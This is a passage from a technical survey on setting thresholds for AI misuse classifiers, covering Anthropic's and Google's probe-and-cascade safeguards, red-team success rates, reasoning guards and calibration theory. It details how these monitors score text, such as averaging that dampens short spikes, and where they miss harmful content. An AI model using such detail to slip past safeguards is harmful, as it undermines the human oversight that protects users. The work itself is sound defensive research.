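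The selected probe is the one Kramár and colleagues used for further experiments. On a million prompts with 1,000 attacks among them, its looser setting would catch about 81 more attacks and wrongly flag about 4,900 more prompts, or 60 false flags for each extra catch. That is a good trade if a miss is as bad as 100 false flags and a bad one if it is only as bad as 20. (The two settings may use different seeds, since the weights also determine which seed has the lowest validation error.)

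The weights also change which classifier looks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly whether a prompt is an attack, has the lowest test error of any classifier when misses have a weight of 5, but ranks eighth when they have a weight of 1. It answers yes or no, so it has no threshold to raise when false positives become relatively more serious. The same change in weight moves the attention probe from ninth place to third, even though the probe misses 92% of the long attack prompts at its stricter setting. These test errors are highly uncertain, so small differences in rank mean little.

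Kramár and colleagues sometimes used a hard limit on the false-positive rate instead of weights. They found this too confusing because the measure jumped whenever a classifier crossed the limit. With 8,283 harmless validation prompts, a limit of 0.1% would allow eight false positives, so a single prompt could determine whether a probe met it.

### Anthropic's refusal-rate target

Anthropic states its operating point as a refusal rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most of their comparisons, they set the threshold so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, but they do not state a cost ratio.

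In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries but defines it as the share of all queries refused, which includes correct refusals. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless queries refused, could therefore be lower. When harmful queries are rare, the overall refusal rate is close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate, because false flags can't outnumber total flags.

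The paper compares four versions of the system. The oldest checks prompts and replies separately, the second checks each reply together with its prompt, the third adds a classifier in front that uses less compute, and the last replaces that classifier with a probe. A vulnerability here is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

| Version | Production traffic refused | Vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost |
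|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 0.073% | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 |
| Prompt and reply together | 0.038% | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 5 | 0.0088 | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

The final version has the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt, but it also refuses more traffic than the previous two versions. Some of its apparent robustness could come from a stricter operating point, and a difference between one vulnerability and two could easily be due to chance. The large reduction in compute is much clearer.

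Most of the drop in the refusal rate came before the architecture changed. The first published version of Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic. Anthropic's later implementation of the same two-classifier design, with its threshold set on WildChat, refused 0.073%, and the new design refused 0.05%. The two implementations of the older design may differ in more than their thresholds, so the threshold may not explain all of the drop between them.

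### A loss for classifiers that can stop a reply

Anthropic's probe scores a reply continuously as Claude writes it. The system can stop the reply if the score crosses the threshold at any point, so a single high score can block a harmless exchange. But the training labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary log loss at every position would treat the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmful. If half of the exchanges with a given opening were harmful, the probe would learn to score that opening at 0.5.

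Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways.

1. They average the probe's raw score, the log odds, over the latest 16 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. They compute the log loss at each position from this average, z, and weight the position in proportion to exp(z/τ). The weights add up to one, and τ, the temperature, is set to 1.

As in Zhu and colleagues' soft loss for partial AUC, a lower temperature concentrates the weight on the highest scores.

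Suppose, leaving the averaging aside, that the probe gives 99 of the 100 positions in a harmless exchange a raw score of −4 and the other a score of +4. With equal weights, the average log loss is only 0.06, because the 99 good scores dilute the single mistake. With the softmax weights, the mistaken position has 97% of the weight and the loss is 3.9, about 67 times as large. Training therefore heavily penalizes a confident false flag that would have stopped the whole reply.

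Suppose the first half of a harmful exchange scores −4 and the second half +4. Equal weights give a loss of 2.0, nearly all of it from the first half, which may be harmless. The same softmax weights reduce the loss to 0.02, so the probe can give the opening a low score as long as it recognizes the harm later.

Averaging dampens very short spikes. If one token has a raw score of +4 and the 15 before it have −4, the average is −3.5, far below the level that triggers a flag. A reply needs sustained evidence of harm to reach a high score. When the system runs, it replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

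To measure the effect of each change, Cunningham and colleagues set every probe to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and compared how many of about 7,000 red-team exchanges, produced by people hired to get around the safeguards, succeeded. Each change lowered the success rate by itself, and the two together lowered it most, to about 1.4% when the probe read all of Claude's layers. The combination also beat two losses based on the highest score so far. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse.

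Comparing probes at one refusal rate is a good test for a team that will deploy at that rate, since no probe can look better just by refusing more. But the training loss includes neither the 0.1% refusal rate nor a cost ratio. It concentrates on the highest scores within an exchange, whereas the peaked losses of Buja and colleagues concentrate on scores near c. The training loss matches how the system uses the scores, and it might help just as much at a refusal rate of 1%.

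Anthropic uses the operating point when it combines the probe with a separate language-model classifier. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the two raw scores and, for each pair of classifiers, chose the weights that let the fewest attacks succeed at a refusal rate of 0.1%. They chose the weights on the test data, which makes the result look better than it should, although equal weights did almost as well. The deployed system gives the probe 55% of the weight.

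An overall refusal rate can hide differences between users. When Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the external classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often. Switching to the probe could therefore cause more wrong refusals for scientists even if the overall rate stayed the same.

### Why a cascade has several operating points

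Both companies combine a low-compute classifier that screens everything with a more compute-intensive one that examines a small share. Such a cascade has at least two thresholds. A false positive at the first stage only uses some extra compute, while one at the last stage affects a user.

The earlier cost of 100 false flags for a miss shows how far apart the thresholds can be. A single classifier would flag messages with a risk above about 0.01. Now add a second classifier that misses 10% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. With the cost of a false flag set at 1, the expected costs for a message with probability of harm p are

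let it through: 100p,

escalate it: 10p + 0.01·(1 − p),

flag it at once: 1 − p.

Letting the message through is cheapest only when p is below about 0.0001, and flagging it at once is cheapest only when p is above about 0.09. Everything in between should go to the second classifier. The single threshold has split into two, one about 90 times lower and one nine times higher. If each use of the second classifier costs 2% as much as a false flag, the lower threshold triples to about 0.0003, while the upper one barely moves. (The example assumes that the second classifier is equally accurate at every first-stage score. In practice, it may do worse on the ambiguous messages it mostly receives.)

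A harmful message that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the cascade can't detect more harm than its first stage does. If the first stage detects 95% of harm and the second detects 90% of the harm that reaches it, the cascade detects 85.5%. The second stage can remove the first stage's false positives. A team should therefore choose the first-stage classifier that detects the most harm when it flags as much traffic as the second stage can examine.

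Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of their two-stage system so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, and the second so that the second-stage classifier alone would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. In the final version, the first stage was a probe that escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges. If the probe had blocked queries itself at that threshold, it would have refused about 110 times as many as the full system did.

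They note that OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, with a fast first stage that detects the topic rather than harm. A topic filter tolerates even more false positives, since harmless questions from biology students also trigger it.

Google's cascade uses both outer thresholds from the worked example. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the rest. To find the two thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every validation prompt to the language model. They then reassign prompts to the probe, starting with the lowest and highest probe scores and always choosing next from the end that adds the least weighted error per language model call avoided. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars overlap.

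This procedure works on any trained probe. Kramár and colleagues mention methods that train the first-stage classifier to be uncertain where the second-stage classifier can help, and say these might perform better but would complicate training. Neither company's loss includes the first stage's low threshold, although cascades might benefit most from targeted training there, because the score has to separate small risks from even smaller ones.

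### Safety margins and wrongly blocked users

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic deliberately sets the cybersecurity classifiers for its most capable models to trigger on many requests it knows are probably benign. The company calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any previous launch. This corresponds to a very low c. The threshold is lower because a miss does more harm when the model is more capable, and because a false flag does less harm now that Anthropic sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them outright.

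The margin changes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes a two-stage design for cybersecurity modeled on Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic chose a wider margin for this model because of its stronger cyber abilities. It still expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than with Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

A developer can widen a safety margin by lowering the threshold or by teaching the classifier to treat more content as harmful. Anthropic used the second method for its biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define the classifier's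 task and retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. This cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

Raising the threshold could also have cut that number, but it would have released the flagged requests that scored lowest under the old rules. Retraining instead changed what the classifier counted as harmful. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggers on dangerous content, but the announcement gives no detection rate, so it is unknown how much more harmful content the new version misses, if any.

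Developers publish few figures on how often they wrongly block users. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. This rate includes both correct and incorrect blocks. It can't be compared with the earlier system's rate of 0.05% of queries, because one session can contain many queries and the newer safeguards cover more subjects. In a developer guide, Anthropic says only that the safeguards are "tuned first for robustness", so benign technical work sometimes triggers them.

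Even the definition of a false positive varies. In a July post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. It deliberately blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, and counts blocked benign requests as false positives. The September system card defines false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block. A harmless request blocked as part of a deliberate safety margin could be a false positive under the first definition but not the second.

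The system card comes closest to reporting a false-positive rate on real traffic. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from two earlier models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many each classifier would block. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than the classifiers for Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The test covers only one kind of harmless work and depends on the language model's judgment of which sessions were defensive.

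User complaints can't fully replace such measurements, because users can report a wrong intervention only if they notice it. Fortune (2026) reports that, after criticism, Anthropic apologized and made Fable 5's safeguards for frontier AI development visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and publish false-positive rates on benign prompts. It also recommends separately assessing each major deployment configuration, since the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms.

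## Do tests on harmful content favour choosing a classifier for its operating point?

A team that knows its operating point can move a trained classifier's threshold, choose among trained classifiers by their error rates at that point (targeted selection), or change the training loss to suit it (targeted training). Tests on harmful content show gains from moving thresholds and from targeted selection. In the test closest to this question, however, calibrating the scores before choosing a classifier worked about as well as targeted selection. We have very little evidence on targeted training, because hardly anyone has trained a harm classifier for a threshold and compared it with one trained the usual way.

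### Choosing a wording for a false-positive target

The closest test of targeted selection involves no training. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models that read both images and text whether an input was unsafe. Each model had to begin its answer with U or S, and its score was the probability of U divided by the combined probability of the two letters. The score depends so heavily on the question's wording that each wording amounts to a separate classifier. Across 15 wordings, the score for a single input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and dataset.

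Weng and colleagues compared three ways to score the images in UnsafeBench, a labeled set. The first used the wording with the lowest log loss on 8,109 training images. The second used the wording that detected the most unsafe training images with at most 5% false positives. The third averaged the scores from all 15 wordings, which needs no labels but takes 15 queries per image. For each method, they set the threshold that gave 5% false positives on the training images, then measured the results on 2,037 test images. The table shows averages over the seven models. Its last column compares the methods at a false-positive rate of exactly 5% on the test images, which requires the test labels.

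| Score | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Detection rate at exactly 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording with the lowest log loss | 5.4% | 17.2% | 16.2% |
| Wording with the best detection at 5% | 5.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% |
| Average of 15 wordings | 6.0% | 29.7% | 26.8% |

Targeted selection detected far more harmful content than selection by log loss, and it detected more on all seven models when false-positive rates were equal. The average also detected more than the log-loss wording on every model. Targeted selection beat the average by only about one point (95% interval 0.02 to 1.9 points), so its main advantage over the average is that it needs one query instead of 15.

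The best wording also depended on the allowed false positive rate. For three of the seven models, the wording that detected the most at 1% false positives was not the one that detected the most at 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since 1% of the safe training images is only about 48 images.

Two of the seven models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, account for about 70% of the gap between targeting and log loss. For the other five, targeting still usefully raises the average detection rate at exactly 5% false positives, from 21.4% with log loss to 26.0%.

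The candidates here differed greatly from one another, so any good selection rule could improve the result a lot. The random seeds that Google DeepMind chose among for its Gemini probes were much more alike, and selection helped far less.

### Why log loss picked poor wordings

For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the wording with the lowest log loss ranked the training images worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.37 respectively. The next table compares Qwen3-VL-8B's two best wordings by log loss on the training images.

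| Wording | Log loss | AUROC | Images misclassified at 0.5 | Errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest log loss | 1.27 | 0.43 | 58.7% | 28.9% |
| Second lowest | 1.38 | 0.78 | 27.7% | 66.5% |

The first wording produced twice as many mistakes, but with less confidence. It had the lower log loss because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Both wordings had a much higher log loss than a constant score of 0.5, which gets 0.69. The scores were so overconfident that log loss mostly measured the overconfidence and reflected little of how well each wording separated safe images from unsafe ones.

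Calibrating the scores before comparing them solves this problem. Weng and colleagues also searched for the combination of wording and recalibration curve with the lowest log loss in cross-validation. The selected combinations detected 28.3% of unsafe test images at a false-positive rate of 5.1%, while the targeted wordings detected 27.7% at exactly 5%. The comparison is approximate because the first result uses thresholds set in advance and the second uses thresholds found in hindsight, but targeting no longer has a visible advantage.

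After recalibration, choosing by log loss led to wordings that ranked images better, although recalibration didn't improve any individual wording's ranking. For three of the seven models, the wording chosen this way was the same as the one chosen by targeting. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against choosing a classifier by the log loss of uncalibrated scores, but it is not evidence that a team with calibrated candidates should choose by detection at 5%.

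### The same choices on a second dataset

Weng and colleagues then applied the chosen wordings and thresholds, unchanged, to HoliSafe-Bench, a set of 4,031 images paired with questions. Against a target of 5%, the false-positive rate was 16.2% for the targeted wordings and 17.4% for both the log-loss wordings and the average. With targeted wordings, the rate for individual models was as different as 1.1% for one and 30.5% for another. Calibration on the first dataset didn't help, as the calibrated single wordings had a false-positive rate of 19.5%.

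At a false-positive rate of exactly 5% on the second dataset, averaging over wordings detected 21.2% of unsafe inputs, compared with 19.8% for the targeted wordings and 12.2% for the log-loss wordings. With Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B excluded, the targeted wordings' lead over the log-loss wordings was 4.6 points on the first dataset but 1.5 on the second, and the log-loss wording did better for two of the remaining five models. When a wording is chosen for its performance at one false-positive rate on one dataset, part of that performance may be specific to the dataset. Averaging doesn't require choosing a wording, which may be why it held up better on the second dataset.

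A threshold can also fail when the traffic stays the same but the underlying language model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested unchanged probes and thresholds after updates to the language model. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across their 18 main comparisons.

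### When AUROC picks the wrong classifier

A classifier can have an AUROC of 0.99 and still detect nothing at false-positive rates below 1%, provided it detects everything at higher rates. Two classifiers with similar AUROCs can therefore perform very differently at a strict operating point.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found such differences among linear probes on 12 small language models. Each probe was trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Among models with an AUROC above 0.96, the detection rate at 1% false positives varied by up to 34 percentage points. The next table compares the averages for two kinds of probe with four published safety classifiers on the same test prompts. One kind uses the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The other adjusts that difference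 to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones as often as possible.

| Classifier | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Probes trained to rank | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference-of-means probes | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

ShieldGemma misses about 70% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, despite an AUROC of 0.939. Llorente-Saguer therefore recommends that researchers always report detection at a low false-positive rate. However, both measures put the table's six rows in the same order, so a team choosing from the table by AUROC would also have made the best choice for a 1% rate. The test set contains only 750 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate corresponds to seven or eight false positives, and chance explains some of the variation between models.

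The two measures do disagree in the test from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that the first section mentioned, where a probe had the highest AUROC but three general-purpose language models did better at low false-positive rates. The probe, called the Iris Cyber Probe, reads the activations of a language model called Beam, and the test used 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. The researchers rescaled partial AUC up to α = 10% so that chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1:

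½ · [1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)].

Here A is the area under the ROC curve up to α. The last column of the table converts the results back to average detection rates.

| Monitor | Full AUROC | Partial AUC to 10% | Average detection rate, 0 to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.962 | 0.867 | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 77% |

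The partial AUCs have standard errors of about 0.01, so the probe is probably worse than DeepSeek on this measure but may not be worse than Kimi. The result also depends on the type of traffic. In long sessions where Beam worked as an agent, the probe did better than all three language models at low false-positive rates.

The researchers also chose settings by performance at the operating point. They tried 108 combinations of settings for each type of probe, and for the types they compared with their own, they kept the combination with the best detection at 5% false positives. They don't report which settings they would have chosen using log loss, so we can't tell from the study whether choosing by operating point helped.

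### Guards that reason before they answer

The clearest case in which two selection criteria favour different classifiers involves reasoning. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. They tested it on nine safety datasets, once with written reasoning before the verdict and once without. In both cases the score was the probability of the word "Unsafe" at the verdict.

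Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning improved accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5, where the model detected 76.9% of unsafe items with a false-positive rate of 15.3%. But when they limited false positives to 1%, the model detected 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 40.0% without it. On two of the nine datasets, the reasoning version detected nothing at that limit. A team that must keep false positives to 1% should therefore leave reasoning off, even though choosing by accuracy would lead it to turn reasoning on.

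This happens because reasoning pushes the model's scores close to 0 or 1, even when its verdict is wrong. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, while without it many were between 0.3 and 0.7. Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token to track the score. For one safe message, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average across the false positives rose similarly. Some rise was inevitable, since the false positives include only safe messages that ended above 0.5, but the scores often came close to 1.

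Extreme scores do damage when they create ties or near-ties at the top. If they keep messages in the right order, a team can set its threshold at 0.999. Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 800 of 1,000 harmful messages and to 500 of 10,000 harmless ones. Flagging every message that scores 1 detects 80% of the harmful messages with a false-positive rate of 5%. A 1% limit allows only 100 false positives, but no threshold can separate the tied messages, so the team must flag all of them or none. Flagging a random fifth of them would meet the limit but detect only 16% of the harmful messages.

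*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports almost exactly this situation. A reasoning guard with three billion parameters gave 99.8% of items a score of zero or one, and at a 1% false-positive budget it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own model, ResponseGuard, scores each item in a single pass without reasoning. Its F1 for harmful replies was 77.3, close to the reasoning guard's 76.6, so the reasoning guard's loss of recall could not be seen from F1. The two guards were trained on the same data but started from different base models, and Na tested only one reasoning guard, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than Chegini and colleagues' does.

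Running the reasoning guard several times and averaging the scores might break some ties, but probably not many, because fresh reasoning changed only 2.5% of Na's verdicts on text. Chegini and colleagues had more success combining the scores from the two modes, which kept the accuracy of reasoning and the other mode's better detection at low false-positive rates. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked poorly compared with reading token probabilities, and on several datasets it detected nothing at a 1% false-positive rate.

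Coarse scores can leave part of a false-positive limit unused, even without reasoning. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, the language models gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100. When false flags were limited to 1% of 3,846 harmless sessions, the Iris Cyber Probe reached the maximum of 38. Kimi K3 stopped at 23, because the next lower threshold would have exceeded the limit.

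### What counts as one false positive?

The same study limits false positives per session, because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. The researchers divided each session into chunks, such as a request or an action by the assistant. They first set separate thresholds for requests and the assistant's output, each giving the same false-positive rate for chunks. They then shifted both thresholds by the same amount until the monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions.

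At this setting, the Iris Cyber Probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set. It flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions but only 0.8% of the chunks in them. Allowing it to flag 5% of harmless chunks would have been a far looser limit. The test sessions had about 19 scored chunks each, so if errors were independent, about 61% of harmless sessions would be flagged. The true figure would be lower because errors tend to cluster in the same sessions, but it would still be well above 5%.

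ResponseGuard has the same problem when it checks a reply after every sentence. With a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose that threshold to catch harm early, and a service with a strict limit on false positives would need a higher one. For either monitor, a comparison at "5% false positives" is hard to interpret unless the team specifies whether the rate is per sentence, message or session.

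### Guard models whose best threshold is far from 0.5

Some widely used guard models perform much better at a threshold other than the usual 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested safety classifiers on prompts and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The F1 of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B was highest at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. The threshold made almost no difference to Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model instructed to classify, which tended to flag too much.

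The F1 peak near a threshold of 0.1 suggests that the two guard models' scores were too low for this test. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all harmful items. Flagging one more item with probability of harm p adds, on average, 2p to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises when 2p is larger than the current F1. The best threshold for a calibrated classifier is therefore half its best F1, or 0.4 if its best F1 is 0.8. A peak near 0.1 suggests that items with a score of 0.1 were much more likely to be harmful than their scores implied.

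A lower threshold fixes this without retraining, so the result supports changing the threshold but isn't evidence about the training loss. It also doesn't show that 0.1 is a good threshold for live traffic, because safe and harmful items are about equally common in two of the benchmark's three parts, and F1 implies a trade-off between misses and false flags that may not suit a given service.

Tasawong and colleagues also looked at items that their annotators had marked as sensitive, meaning neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. The models often scored these items close to 0 or 1 rather than in the middle, a problem that no threshold can fix. A platform that sends items with middling scores to human reviewers would therefore miss many of those that most need a human decision.

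### Has anyone trained the same guard model both ways?

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains the same guard model twice, once with ordinary log loss and once with a loss aimed at a threshold, and then compares how much harmful content each version detects at the same false-positive rate. Thorat and Caines did something similar with partial AUC, but for AI-written text, and they changed other parts of the training along with the loss. Anthropic compared several losses for its probe at a refusal rate of 0.1%, but none of those losses depended on that rate.

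Llorente-Saguer's probes show how much the fitting method can matter at a strict operating point. The two kinds of probe in the table above used the same activations and the same 200 training prompts, and their weights were only about nine degrees apart on average. Yet training to rank, rather than taking the difference of means, raised detection at 1% false positives by nine points, while AUROC rose by only 0.007. The ranking objective is a smooth version of the full AUROC, so it doesn't target low false-positive rates, and the experiment doesn't compare it with log loss. The result shows that a better objective can help at 1% false positives, but not that the objective has to target that rate.

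*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* has the best-controlled comparison of training methods, but it varies the labels, not the threshold. The researchers trained the same type of probe with either one label per chunk or one label per session, at three learning rates. The table shows the partial AUC up to a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Learning rate | Labels in training | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding harmful sessions |
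|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | Chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| 0.0003 | Session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |
| 0.001 | Chunk | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| 0.001 | Session | 0.654 | 0.624 | 0.960 |
| 0.003 | Chunk | 0.889 | 0.843 | 0.939 |
| 0.003 | Session | 0.596 | 0.624 | 0.950 |

In all three pairs, classifiers trained on session labels were slightly better at finding harmful sessions, and those trained on chunk labels were far better at finding the harmful part. A team should therefore decide whether it will stop a session or a single action before it trains the classifier. Both versions used the same kind of log loss, so the comparison supports matching the training to the decision in general but doesn't show whether a loss concentrated near the threshold would add anything.

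In a simple direct test, a developer could fine-tune one guard model several times on the same data, using log loss for half the runs and, for the other half, a loss that peaks at c or covers only false-positive rates within the budget. The developer would choose the final checkpoint by the same rule in both groups, preferably detection at the budget, so that a gain from checkpoint selection isn't mistaken for a gain from the loss. They would then set every model's threshold on the same harmless messages and compare detection on new traffic.

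The main expense would be the test data. The developer would need many harmful messages, as well as the large sample of harmless ones that a small false-positive budget requires. With 1,000 harmful messages, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A test of that size could reliably detect a gain as large as the one targeted selection achieved on the first image dataset, but it could easily miss a gain of one point.

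## What does a calibrated score offer when policy or traffic changes?

A classifier trained for one threshold may later have to work at others, because other teams use different thresholds, the platform tightens its policy, or harmful traffic becomes more common. Teams can adapt a calibrated score to many such changes without retraining the classifier. But guard models are often badly calibrated, and a correction that works on one kind of traffic may fail on another.

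### One predictor for many losses

When a model is misspecified, no single setting of its parameters is best for every loss. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by letting the predictor be more complex than the rules it is compared with. Given a family of losses and a comparison class of rules, such as all linear scores, an omnipredictor is a single predictor that does almost as well on each loss in the family as the best rule in the class for that loss. Each user converts its predictions into actions with a simple formula that depends only on the user's loss, much as the plug-in rule applies c.

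Their illustration resembles Buja and colleagues' example with fan-shaped boundaries. No linear score can serve every user in it, so the omnipredictor can't be linear.

The method uses multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups as well as overall. In Gopalan and colleagues' version, the predictor sorts messages into groups and gives each message a score equal to the fraction of harmful messages in its group. Within a group, the covariance between the label and any rule in the comparison class must be small, at most α on average over the groups. Once the score is known, the rules therefore add almost no linear information about which messages are harmful.

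In the earlier example with four types of message, let the comparison class contain the two features, mentions of weapons and insults. If types A and B share a group, both get a score of 0.06, but the covariance between the label and x₁, the weapon feature, is −0.02 in that group because the messages that mention a weapon are less often harmful. An algorithm with a small enough α has to split the group. With α = 0, each type must have its own group, so the predictor outputs the true probabilities and gives the right decision at both c = 0.05 and c = 0.75, which no linear score could do.

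The theorem covers convex losses and says that

excess loss over the best rule in the class ≤ 2αB + ε,

where B limits how fast the loss changes with the action, and ε is zero for most common losses. The proof looks at one group at a time.

1. Take any rule in the class and replace its outputs by two averages, one over the harmful messages in the group and one over the harmless ones. Because the loss is convex, this can't raise the rule's expected loss.
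2. The small covariance means that the two averages are almost equal, so the rule does little better than a constant.
3. The best constant depends only on the group's share of harm, which is the predictor's score. The user's formula picks that constant.

If the two kinds of error have losses c and 1 − c, with c = 0.05, then B is 0.95 and the bound is 1.9α. When 1% of messages are harmful, flagging nothing gives an average loss of 0.0095 per message. Guaranteeing an excess loss of at most a tenth of that requires an α of about 0.0005. For weighted sums of rules, α must be smaller still, by a factor proportional to the total weight. The running time grows as a power of 1/α. The algorithm also needs a weak learner, a routine that finds a rule slightly better than guessing whenever the class contains a reasonably good one.

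The guarantee leaves out an important kind of competitor, a linear score with a cutoff, which is the kind of rule that maximum utility estimation fits. Suppose three features are each present in half of all messages, independently, and a message is harmful exactly when an even number of them are present. No single feature is correlated with harm, so putting all messages in one group passes the test. Every message then gets a score of 0.5, and any decision based on that score is wrong half the time. The linear rule "flag if at least two features are present" is wrong only a quarter of the time. A team could add such yes-or-no rules to the comparison class, but it would then need a weak learner for them, which brings back much of the search problem that makes maximum utility hard to compute.

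Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) recounts a stronger theorem that also covers nonconvex losses. It replaces multicalibration with ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy tests the predictor against each rule over all messages together instead of separately at each score. These tests must go beyond linear correlation, because the constant score of 0.5 in the last example is calibrated and passes every linear test. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) treats data that arrive one item at a time. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) shows that learning an omnipredictor takes hardly more data than minimizing a single loss, but the algorithm assumes a routine that can find the best rule in the class, and its predictor is randomized.

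Multicalibration is already in commercial use. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a production system that applies gradient-boosted decision trees repeatedly until the predictions are close to multicalibrated. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that such methods converge, but its experiments show that training has to stop early, at a point chosen on held-out data.

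### Calibration for people who only make decisions

A user who only chooses between two actions needs less than full calibration. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced decision calibration, which requires only that a given set of decision makers can't tell the predicted probabilities from the true ones. For a single probability of harm and one threshold, this means that the average score must match the share of harmful messages both among those flagged and among the rest. If a team flags 1,300 messages with an average score of 0.62, for example, about 800 of them should be harmful. The team can then estimate the average loss from its decisions using the scores alone.

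Decision calibration matters more when a classifier spreads its probability over many categories, because full calibration takes an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of categories. For decision makers with a limited number of actions, decision calibration needs only a polynomial amount, and it improved decisions in tests on skin lesions and ImageNet photographs. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions.

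In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) show that when a forecaster doesn't know the users' loss functions, forecasts optimized for one score, such as the Brier score, can leave some users with large losses, while calibrated forecasts protect everyone. But calibration is stricter than necessary and slow to achieve. In the worst case, any method's total calibration error over T forecasts grows at least as fast as T^0.528. They propose U-calibration instead, which measures the largest regret under any bounded proper loss, and give a method that keeps this regret to the order of √T. It is fairly simple to check, because the largest regret under losses that put all their weight at a single threshold is within a factor of two of the largest regret overall.

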